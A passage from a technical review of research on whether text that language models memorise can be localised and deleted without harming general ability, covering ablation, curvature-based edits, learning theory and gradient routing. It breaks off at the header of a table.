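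The best method, Hard Concrete, looks for the smallest set of active neurons that keeps the loss on the sentence low. When fine-tuning altered 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, the top 0.1 per cent of neurons in Hard Concrete's ranking included 46.4 per cent of the altered ones, and the top 0.5 per cent included 82.3 per cent. Random guessing would find 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. Integrated gradients, which adds up a neuron's effect on the prediction as its activity rises from zero to its normal value, found 29.3 and 39.6 per cent at the same two cutoffs. Some of the altered neurons that the methods missed may not have mattered, since the model does not necessarily use a fine-tuned neuron for the sentence.

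The second test used text that the models had memorised in pretraining, and nobody knows the true location of such text in a model. Chang and colleagues collected 505 memorised sequences for each of two Pythia models. They ablated the neurons found for one sequence and measured the effect on that sequence, on the other memorised sequences and on ordinary text. Accuracy, again the share of tokens predicted correctly, was close to 100 per cent before ablation. The results below are for Pythia 6.9B with 0.5 per cent of the neurons ablated in every layer except the lowest.

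| How the neurons were chosen | Accuracy on the target sequence | Accuracy on other memorised sequences | Change in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | 0.37 |
| At random | −0.2 points | −0.1 points | 0.02 |

Both methods found neurons that matter far more for the target text than random neurons do, so they localised it to a degree, but they did not isolate it. After the most effective ablation, the model still predicted about 42 per cent of the target's tokens correctly, and without a reference model there is no way to tell whether that is normal for text it never trained on. The more a method damaged the target, the more it tended to damage other memorised text.

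In GPT-2 XL, ablating the neurons for one postal address also hurt recall of other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method was imprecise or the model really uses the same neurons for related texts. If it does, a developer could not delete one poem and keep the rest. The second condition for isolation could still hold, because reciting the Bible is not part of general ability. A developer might be able to delete a whole group of related texts together, and for that purpose, damage to the model's performance on ordinary text matters more than damage to its recall of other memorised sequences.

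Chang and colleagues also found that ablating neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased the target more effectively than ablating the same total number in a single layer. The only exception was one low layer, where ablating neurons also badly damaged the other memorised sequences. As with the image classifiers, no layer seems to hold a memorised item on its own.

### How much recitation relies on general ability

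Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, came closer to a proper comparison by training their own reference models. They took snapshots of Pythia and continued training two copies of each, one on the original data and the other on the same data with new sequences inserted at fixed intervals. Each sequence was 256 tokens long and came from a web page published after Pythia's data was collected. The two copies therefore differed in little except the inserted text.

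Later snapshots, which predicted text better in general, memorised longer stretches of the inserted sequences. The models also usually memorised natural text better than the same tokens shuffled. If a model stored each sequence as an arbitrary string under a unique label, word order should make little difference. Huang, Yang and Potts infer that the model memorises only some of the tokens and predicts the rest as it would in any other text. Consistent with this, the version that had never trained on the sequences correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorised passages.

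For the other three quarters, they copied internal values from the memorising model into the reference model while both processed the same prompt. Copying the values from one layer could make the reference model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. The information needed for a longer stretch was therefore not available at any single point.

They then checked which model's weights were necessary. For the MLP part of a layer, they compared three transplants. One left out the MLP's contribution from the memorising model, another supplied its input, and the last supplied its finished output. If these produce the memorised token at rates p_none, p_in and p_out, the share of the effect that the reference model's own weights can reproduce is

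$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

If the rates are 10, 40 and 60 per cent, R is 0.6, which means that the reference model's weights, which were never trained on the text, can supply 60 per cent of this layer's contribution to recalling it. R was above 0.5 in most layers of the 160-million-weight model, for both attention and MLPs. It fell to about 0.3 in a few low layers, which Huang, Yang and Potts think are likely to hold memorised information. Eichin and colleagues also found that memorised sequences have their strongest effects in the lower layers.

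Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that memorisation is so bound up with general ability that it will be very hard to remove without harm, but the evidence supports only part of this. The transplants show that recitation relies heavily on general machinery, which is compatible with isolation. The quarter of tokens that the reference model also predicts were not memorised in the counterfactual sense, so they do not need to be removed. Proving isolation impossible would require showing that general ability depends on the weights that differ between the two models, and a transplant that produces a memorised token does not test that.

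*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found the same one-sided pattern, in which the parts of a model involved in reasoning appeared to be a subset of those involved in memorisation. Memorisation may therefore also need parts that reasoning does not. Small transformers trained on addition problems, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers, memorised the wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly. Even on the memorised problems, the correct first digit was often readable from the middle layers before the wrong one replaced it near the output. In a second task, the model had to link two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on. Removing the mentor's identity from the model's internal values also impaired recall of memorised wrong answers, even though a model could have memorised them without it.

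Testing edited models with altered prompts gave more direct evidence against clean removal. Huang, Yang and Potts applied three deletion methods to a 125-million-weight GPT-Neo model, each aimed at a 50-token passage that the model recited after a particular 50-token prompt. They then moved the start or end of the prompt or replaced words with similar ones. For the two methods based on fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22 to 56 per cent. The third method switched off selected neurons, but the model could still recite some of the text without them, as the average longest match rose from 4 tokens with the original prompt to 14 with moved prompts.

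### Natural stories and random canaries

If natural text is hard to separate because it shares so much with other text, random text should be easier. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with canaries, which are artificial, highly unusual sequences that researchers add to training data to study memorisation. They trained some models, with about 344 million weights, on 100 repeated children's stories, and trained others in the same way except that the 100 repeated stories had random tokens attached. They then used the two methods from the table above, Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, to find and ablate the neurons responsible for the repeated text.

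Integrated gradients worked well on the canaries. Ablation raised their loss sharply and did little damage to the prediction of new stories. On the natural stories, the same method removed less of the memorised text and did more damage. Hard Concrete had trouble with both kinds, but did worse on the natural stories. Ghosal and colleagues also note that the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new stories fell together during training, so there was no separate phase in which the model only memorised. Canaries are common in research on memorisation, and the weaker results on natural stories suggest that a deletion method can pass a test on canaries and still fail on the books and articles that developers need to delete.

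The size of the contrast is harder to judge, because the experiment measures forgetting as the rise in loss after ablation, without comparing it to a reference model. If a canary's tokens are drawn uniformly from 50,000 possibilities, a model that has never trained on it has a loss of about 10.8 nats per token, compared with perhaps 1.5 for a simple story. The loss on a canary can therefore rise about seven times as far before the model has forgotten it completely, so the same rise means less forgetting for a canary than for a story. The damage to new stories does not have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

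The 100 repeated stories also made up an unusually large share of the training data (12,800 of 32,800 documents), so the model must have learned much of its general skill from them. In a large web collection, a single repeated document contributes far less to general skill, so deleting it might do less harm. But a scarce source that developers repeat on purpose, such as good medical text, may be closer to the experiment.

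These results seem to conflict with those of Eichin and colleagues, who stopped Pythia from reciting memorised text, mostly natural English, with little apparent harm to the model. The choice of measure could explain much of the difference. An ablation that lowers the probability of one token in 32 from 0.99 to 0.4 can make a sequence fail the extraction test, but it raises the average loss by only about 0.03 nats. Raising a memorised story's loss to that of a reference model means removing the memorising model's advantage on nearly all of the story's tokens. Small edits can stop extraction, but the experiments that measured loss or token accuracy found that even larger edits fall short of the reference level.

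### Testing localisation against a known location

When an attempt to delete memorised text fails, the text may have had no separate location, or the method may have missed it. Comparing localisation methods with each other does not help, because they could make the same mistakes. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose where the information would be stored before the model trained on it. Chang and colleagues had also done this, but *LACUNA* did it on a much larger scale and alongside ordinary training text.

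They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on 4.3 billion tokens of general text mixed with personal details of 1,200 made-up people. They divided the people into six groups and picked a different random 5 per cent of the eligible weights for each group. Text about a group could change only the weights picked for it, while general text could change all the weights. The models were meant to forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three. On four standard benchmarks, the models performed about as well as before.

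Boglioni and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods and checked whether each had changed the right weights. They scored each weight by how strongly the method had altered it, then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups would score higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every weight in the forget groups scored higher than every weight elsewhere. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable result for each method.

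For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the method that best suppressed the details, scored 0.515. It suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" that was given the correct weights and could edit only those, but the oracle scored 0.915, which is high by design. Suppressing the output is therefore very weak evidence that a method has reached the weights where training put the information.

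To test whether the email addresses were gone, the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on other people's personal details and then prompted them up to 200 times for each address. The oracle model leaked the fewest addresses, followed by SimNPO, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit left large parts of the forgotten set recoverable. For driver's licence and phone numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did. The oracle and SimNPO also use different training objectives, so the location of the edits may not explain the whole difference between them for email addresses.

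*LACUNA* tests localisation, but its models do not meet the definition of isolation. The chosen weights already contributed to general ability before the models were trained on the personal details, and training on general text kept changing those weights afterwards. The results also do not show where ordinary training would have stored the details, because the restriction on updates determined their location. They do show that current methods can miss a location that exists, so failure to remove a text from an ordinary model is weak evidence that the text has no location of its own. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest that confining sensitive data to chosen parts during training may be better.

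Most of the evidence on natural text comes from a few older models. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) explains that research on memorisation usually relies on Pythia or the related GPT-NeoX because researchers need access to the full training data. Larger models have more room to store texts separately, but they memorise more of them, and these experiments do not show which effect matters more.

### Why training may prefer a shared solution

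Ghosal and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect entanglement, where the same parts of a model serve both memorised text and general ability. Their theorem concerns a much simpler system than a language model.

1. **The network is linear.** It multiplies an input by one table of weights and then by another, with no non-linear function in between. The two tables together act as a single table, W.
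2. **One example repeats.** The training set has many examples that appear once and one that appears several times. Training minimises the squared error.
3. **Semantic and noise directions are separate.** Each input has a semantic part, which carries general features, and a noise part. The noise part of the repeated example has length 1 and is at right angles to the noise parts of all the others, so it identifies that example uniquely.
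4. **General ability needs only the semantic part.** Let W* be the smallest table that fits all the examples seen once, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm). W* uses only semantic directions. It uses at least three of them, and its strengths along them, called singular values, add up to less than one half.
5. **The repeated example needs a correction.** W* gives the wrong output for it. The necessary change, Δ, has a length greater than 1 and is at right angles to every output that W* can produce.
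6. **Training finds the smallest solution.** The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, from a special starting point. An earlier theorem guarantees that in this case training ends at the smallest table that fits all the data.

One way to memorise the repeated example is to add a correction that responds only to its noise direction, v:

$$W_{\text{dis}}=W^*+\Delta v^{\top}$$

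This solution is perfectly separate. Subtracting the correction gives back W*, and the output for every other example stays the same. Because the correction is at right angles to everything in W*, the squared sizes simply add up:

$$\|W_{\text{dis}}\|^2=\|W^*\|^2+\|\Delta\|^2$$

The alternative is an entangled solution, which spreads the correction over the r directions that W* already uses and one new direction. Ghosal and colleagues define it so that the strength along each direction grows by at most ‖Δ‖/(r+1). If σ_i are the singular values of W*, this gives

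$$\|W_{\text{ent}}\|^2\le\|W^*\|^2+\frac{2\|\Delta\|}{r+1}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i+\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{r+1}$$

With nine directions and a correction of length 2, the separate solution adds 4 to the table's squared size, while the entangled solution adds at most 0.2 from the middle term and 0.4 from the last. Spreading the correction makes the table smaller because, when squared, one large change counts more than many small ones. Since training ends at the smallest table that fits the data, it cannot end at the separate solution.

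The proof assumes that an entangled solution of this kind exists and fits every example. This is a substantial assumption, because changing the semantic directions also changes the outputs for other examples, unless their noise parts offset the change. If the other examples leave little freedom to change those directions, such a solution may not exist.

Even if every premise holds, the theorem only rules out training that ends at exactly W_dis, and does not limit how far from W_dis it ends. A network that stored 99 per cent of the correction in the noise direction and 1 per cent in semantic directions would satisfy the theorem, and deleting the noise part would remove nearly all of the memorised example with almost no damage to the network's other performance. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that entanglement is inherent in current training methods, which goes well beyond this result. Unlike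 the network in the theorem, real language models have non-linear layers and attention, use a different loss, and train in finite steps from other starting points, and nobody has shown that their features divide into semantic and noise directions.

The theorem does identify a plausible cause, since gradient descent can lead to small changes in the network's existing features rather than a separate store for each text. This depends on the training procedure, so limiting which weights a document can change, or which neurons are active while the model trains on it, could lead to a different solution.

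## Facts, arithmetic and rare examples: between memorised and general

A developer can delete what a model memorised and keep its general ability only if the two are distinct. A recited story is easy to tell apart from the grammar it shares with other stories, at least in principle. A fact that appears in only one document is harder to classify. Suppose a single web page in the training data describes the symptoms of a rare disease. A model trained on that page can answer new questions about the disease, but a model trained without it cannot. By the counterfactual standard, the first model memorised the symptoms, but its ability to answer new questions also counts as generalisation.

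### Why the most accurate model may have to memorise

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data no learner can get close to the best possible accuracy without memorising individual examples. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to examples such as photographs. Feldman applies counterfactual memorisation to labels, so a model has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right only when it trained on that example.

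Feldman assumes that the data consist of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from particular angles, and that a few are common while many are rare. The learner is not given their frequencies in advance, and for many of them it cannot predict the label until it has trained on at least one member. A dataset of n examples will then contain many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. Some come from subpopulations that each make up about 1/n of all data, and these matter for accuracy because there are many of them and similar examples will turn up later. Others are outliers that will almost never recur. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise both to predict later examples of the first kind accurately.

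The theorem puts a price on not doing so:

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\ \ge\ \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{singletons that the model gets wrong}],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In this formula, err(A) is the expected error of a training procedure A on new examples, opt is the lowest error that any learner could achieve, and α is the frequency of a subpopulation. τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once, and so the chance that the next example comes from it. Feldman's numerical case has 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are then singletons, the only examples from their subpopulations, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that guesses their labels among ten equally common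 classes gets nine in ten wrong, which adds about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to an optimal error of about 15 per cent.

Experiments on image classifiers provide some support. In follow-up work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that removing memorised examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy on new images. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model's accuracy on the test image depended on having trained on the other.

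### Storing details that do not matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the argument from labels to whole examples, using a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits. Each training example contains a subpopulation's name and the start of its string, cut off at a random length and with some bits flipped at random. At test time the model receives another such example and must predict the next bit.

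Because the strings are random, the model can predict a bit only if it stored that bit from training. The test may ask about any position, so the model has to store the whole example. It also has to store the flipped bits, since nothing in a single example shows which ones they are. For a learner whose error approaches the optimum, Brown and colleagues prove that

$$I(X_S;M\mid P)=(1-o(1))\,H(X_S\mid P)$$

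X_S stands for the singletons, M for the trained model and P for the true distribution, including the correct strings. The right-hand side is the information about the singletons, including the random errors, that someone who knew P would still lack. The left-hand side is the amount of that information in the model, and the equation means that the model contains nearly all of it. When there are as many examples as subpopulations and the subpopulations are equally common, about 37 per cent of the examples are singletons.

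The result depends on the amount of data. With many more examples than subpopulations, singletons disappear, and the learner can work out the true strings and discard the errors. The proof also assumes that one subpopulation provides no information about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for natural language, but expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear whether such results carry over to more typical datasets. Later theoretical work, including *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), continues to find simplified problems in which memorisation is necessary.

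These theorems imply less about verbatim text than their titles suggest. Feldman's theorem is about labels. Brown and colleagues' bound is about how much information the model contains, and prompting may not recover that information. Most of a story's exact wording doesn't help predict other stories, so a good model could in principle keep the useful part and lose the rest. Famous quotations are an exception, because new documents repeat them word for word.

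Neither theorem restricts where a model stores the information. A model that kept every singleton in a separate block of weights would satisfy both, so they are not evidence of entanglement. But deleting that block would make the model worse on new examples of the same rare kinds. The information in it would be both memorised and necessary for general ability, so the two conditions for isolation would contradict each other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the loss could extend further, because memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

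### Memorised facts that become general later

What counts as general can also change after training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained language models for 20 passes on 100 made-up facts per relation. Each fact was written as two names joined by a meaningless token, such as a person, the token and the person's mother. Afterwards the models gave the right name with high probability when the prompt contained the token, but not when the prompt was an ordinary question.

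Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on some of the same facts, phrased as an ordinary question. After one pass, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the remaining facts were asked about in the same way. The models could also answer in other languages. They generalised better when they had memorised the facts more thoroughly before fine-tuning. For facts about authors, a model that had first trained on them for 3 passes answered 35 per cent of differently worded questions correctly, compared with 98 per cent after 20 passes.

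Before the fine-tuning, the model would have seemed only to recite the memorised pairs. A developer who deleted them then would have seen little change in how well the model answered questions, but would have removed the knowledge that made the later improvement possible.

### Separating weights by how many texts use them

If memorised and general are the ends of a range, it should be possible to place different abilities along it. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this by removing the parts of a model's weights that matter to few texts and measuring what the model could no longer do.

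They identify these parts by the curvature of the loss. Take a trained model with weights θ and change the weights by a small amount ε in some direction d, which may involve many weights at once. Near the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, so the change in loss is roughly

$$L(\theta+\varepsilon d)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,d^{\top}Hd$$

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and dᵀHd is the curvature in direction d. A small change to the weights in that direction raises the loss sharply if the curvature is high and barely affects it if the curvature is near zero.

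Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation. But when the loss is averaged over many texts, a direction that matters a lot to one text can look flatter than one that matters slightly to all of them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 500 for a single memorised text and zero for 9,999 others, while another has a curvature of 2 for all 10,000. The first direction's average curvature is 0.05, which is 40 times smaller than the second's.

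For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to calculate. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which handles each table of weights W separately:

$$F_W\approx G\otimes A,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$$

F_W is the part of the Fisher information matrix, a standard substitute for the Hessian, that belongs to W. The list a contains the numbers that enter the table, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that leave it. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by all of A, so two fairly small tables, A and G, are enough to estimate the curvature of every component of W. A component has high curvature if texts often produce inputs in its input direction and the loss is often sensitive to outputs in its output direction.

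The edit has five steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and record a and g for the chosen tables.
2. Calculate A and G and find their eigenvectors, which are the independent directions along which each table only stretches or shrinks. Call those of G u_i, with strengths λ_i, and those of A v_j, with strengths μ_j.
3. Rewrite the weights as a sum of components, W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j.
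4. Rank the components by their curvature, λ_iμ_j, and keep the highest until they account for 60 per cent of the total.
5. Set every other C_ij to zero and add up what is left to get the new table.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to the input side of the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo 2 7B. The procedure needs no list of texts to forget, although they used known memorised sequences to choose the layers and the 60 per cent threshold. The separation is partial. At the MLP input of layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26 per cent more strongly to other text.

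### What the edit removed

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses a list of memorised texts to learn which MLP weights to switch off. They trained or tuned both methods on half of a set of memorised web sequences and on none of the historical quotations. The web-text results below are for the other half of the web sequences.

| | Unedited model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
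|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised web text recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Memorised quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on held-out text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

Even when Merullo and colleagues also counted outputs that differed from the original by up to a quarter of their tokens, the model recited only 8.8 per cent of the web sequences and 23.8 per cent of the quotations after the curvature edit. They do not claim that the edit removed the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back. The rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.18 nats per token, a noticeable loss of general ability.

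That average conceals large differences between tasks. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when the model had to rely on its weights, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

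In mathematics, the edited model often seemed to keep its reasoning but lose some of its ability to calculate. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The unedited model calculates 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then adds all three numbers to get 260. The edited model writes the same steps in the same words and gets both multiplications right, but gives the total as 220. This is a selected example, and the two models' outputs were not always so alike. The benchmark scores fit the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while computer science stayed at about 26 per cent.

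The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and sorted them roughly by how often the two linked names occur together in training text. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78 per cent of its original value. The edited model could still correctly continue some very common memorised text, such as the preamble to the US Constitution, but it wrongly placed Privet Drive, the Dursleys' street in the Harry Potter books, in London.

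This suggests the edit sorts weights by how much text uses them, which is not quite the same as sorting them by memorisation. A skill that few texts require can therefore look like a memorised passage. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a similar competition during training, in which updates from frequent tasks undo what a small model has learned from a rare task before that task appears again.

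### Shared storage or a blunt edit

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on the same kind of specialised weight directions as recited text. Goodfire, the company where they did the work, compares this in its explanation, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, to people using memorised multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. The measurements partly support this suggestion. In the edited layers, simple sums activated the flattest directions more strongly, relative to the most curved ones, than ordinary text did. By the same measure, questions supplied with a source activated the flattest directions less strongly than memorised text did.

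A language model with a built-in memory shows a similar split between recalling facts and reading. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a model with a large table of stored values, which it looks up using the last two or three tokens. With the table switched off, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual benchmarks and 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. The model was trained with the table on, so some of the drop may come from the sudden change. The experiment supports a separation between facts and reading, but it did not test recitation of long passages, so it cannot show that facts and recited text share storage.

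The simpler explanation is that the edit is imprecise and arithmetic is easily disrupted. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, while a summary can still be good despite many small errors. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers from several models to make them smaller. Removing certain single layers from Llama 3.1 8B, particularly near the middle, made it fail at sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, while its summaries stayed about as good. When they removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the model on answers from the original, it kept about 90 per cent of its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63 per cent of its performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Arithmetic can therefore suffer first even when an edit isn't aimed at memorised text.

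The choice of weights to edit matters as well as the overall amount of damage. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit but did much less harm to arithmetic. Accuracy on GSM8K, the benchmark with the sheep problem, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent after the curvature edit but only to 61.0 per cent after BalancedSubnet. On TriviaQA without a source, the score fell by just over one point after BalancedSubnet and by 13 after the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet harmed other abilities more, including putting words in alphabetical order, where the score fell from 13.6 to 0.4 per cent. The score on the set of 26 factual relations also fell by well over half.

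BalancedSubnet does not show that memorised text can be removed without harming arithmetic, though. It left most of the quotations intact. On many of the memorised prompts it did affect, the model repeated the word "measure", which suggests that the edit made the model detect such prompts and output nonsense. The passages may still have been in the weights.

The results also don't show that a sum and a recited passage use the same weights. The curvature edit removes many flat components together. Some could serve arithmetic and others recitation, with nothing in common except that few texts use them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which Merullo co-wrote, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It describes a mechanism for addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, adds the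 remainders separately, and combines the results. The model uses the same mechanism to work out that six months after August is February, by adding 6 to 8. This is a general method, not a table of memorised sums. However, Merullo and colleagues edited a different model, OLMo 2. The mechanism's importance in ordinary use is also uncertain, because the researchers had to push Llama's internal values far beyond their normal range to control its output. But if OLMo 2 has something similar, an edit that removes rarely used weights could break it without touching any memorised sum.

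The evidence therefore favours a combination of the two explanations. The edit especially affects rarely used weights, which serve exact calculation and rare facts as well as recitation. It is still unclear whether individual weights serve more than one of these purposes. Removing the flat components in small groups would help answer this, because if the storage is separate, removing some groups should affect recitation but not arithmetic.

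### Which abilities an isolation test has to cover

A test of isolation can compare the edited model with what a reference model, trained without the deleted text, would be able to do. A model trained without a few hundred recited passages would still be able to add, so a loss of arithmetic after deleting them is damage, however the model does arithmetic. Losing a rare fact that also appears elsewhere in the training data is damage for the same reason. If a fact appeared only in the deleted text, the reference model would not be able to state it, so an edited model that still can has kept some of the text's information.

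Feldman's argument matters for deletion in this last case. If the model can learn the same thing from other documents, it can keep that knowledge after a scarce medical article is deleted. If it can't, the developer has to decide whether the knowledge must be deleted too, whatever storage method is used.

The test must at least measure exact arithmetic, factual recall without a source and performance on rare kinds of text, each separately from the average loss. Rare facts need their own score because results on common facts can hide the damage. Logical reasoning and questions with a supplied source are also worth measuring, but on their own they are weak evidence of isolation. The curvature edit would have passed a test limited to those two, even though it lowered the model's mathematics score by about a third.

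## Confining chosen text to chosen neurons by masking gradients

In ordinary training, every document can change every weight, but a developer can instead choose in advance which weights a document may change. If a document changes only one small group of weights, it has no direct effect on the others, and the developer can delete that group later.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general way of doing this. Each gradient step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the text, and a backward pass, in which the program works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradients. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks some of the gradients in the backward pass. For a neuron with activity a and a mask m of 0 or 1, the program replaces a with

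$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

The function stop(a) has the same value as a, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The new activity a′ therefore always equals a, so the prediction does not change, but where m is 0, no gradient flows back through the neuron. The researcher chooses the masks for each document or each token.

Cloud and colleagues add new neurons to some layers before training so that they can later delete chosen knowledge. When the model trains on target text, which contains that knowledge, all the neurons take part in the prediction. The new neurons learn normally, but the original neurons in those layers learn slowly, not at all, or even in the opposite direction. On other text, all the neurons take part and learn. After training, they delete the new neurons and fine-tune the model for a few steps on other text to repair the damage.

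The repair step was important. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (1.94 nats) than on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge (1.69 nats). After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and a brief retraining on two biology documents, the loss was 0.18 nats above its original level on the biology text and only 0.03 nats above on web text. Much of what the model needed for ordinary text was therefore still there or quick to relearn, but its predictions had come to depend on the neurons meant for virology.

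### Two objections from a test with repeated stories

Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter version on their training set of 100 repeated children's stories and many unrepeated ones. They split the neurons in each MLP layer into a memorisation group, which held 5, 10 or 30 per cent of them, and a general group. The repeated stories could change only the memorisation group's weights, and the other stories only the general group's. All the neurons stayed active in every forward pass.

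This model predicted new stories considerably worse than a model trained normally on the same data, even before deletion. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, although repeating them had helped the normally trained model predict new ones. Cloud and colleagues had seen a similar problem in a small model trained on children's stories. The more text they had routed, the higher the model's loss after deletion on the stories they wanted to keep.

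Deleting the memorisation neurons then made the predictions even worse, and this extra damage grew during training. Ghosal and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation, in which the two groups of neurons adjust to each other even though they learn from different text. Suppose the right output for an ordinary story is 10 and the memorisation neurons contribute 3. Training on that story can't change the memorisation neurons, so the general neurons learn to contribute 7. Deleting the memorisation neurons then leaves an output of 7 instead of 10.

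Both drawbacks may be larger here than in practice, because the repeated stories made up a large share of the training data. Ghosal and colleagues also chose the size of the memorisation group, the learning rate and the weight decay based on the loss before deletion, so their selection did not favour settings that make deletion safe. Their procedure has no repair step. But the first drawback comes from the design itself, and repairing the model on other text cannot teach the general neurons what they would have learned from the repeated stories.

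### How far co-adaptation grows

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a theorem about co-adaptation in a simplified network. The network is linear and has two layers, of which only the second learns. Its output table has a part G for the general neurons and a part M for the memorisation neurons, and both start at zero. The network trains once on the text to be isolated, which changes only M, and then takes N steps on ordinary examples, which change only G. For an ordinary example with input s, correct output y and learning rate γ, each step is

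$$G \leftarrow G + \gamma\,(y - Gs - Ms)\,s^{\top}$$

A reference network trains on the same ordinary examples in the same order but never on the isolated text. Its training steps are the same except that they lack the term Ms. Compared with the reference, G therefore moves a little at every step towards cancelling whatever M contributes to that example. Deleting M removes its contribution, but G keeps the changes that were offsetting it.

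The formal version of the theorem gives a lower limit for the difference between the network after deletion, f_d, and the reference network, f̂:

$$\|f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\|\ \ge\ N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\|x\|$$

Here c is the smallest overlap (inner product) between any two training inputs, and it must be positive. The formal bound grows only until N is about 1/γ, then shrinks towards zero because (1 − γ)^N falls faster than N rises. It therefore does not support the informal statement in the main text, where Ghosal and colleagues say the difference is at least a constant times N, which would mean that the damage grows without limit.

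A shrinking lower bound does not mean that the damage shrinks. The simplest case shows what happens. If every input is the number 1 and the memorisation neurons contribute 1 to every output, the difference is exactly 1 − (1 − γ)^N. With a learning rate of 0.01, this gives:

| Ordinary steps since the isolated text | Lower bound in the theorem | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
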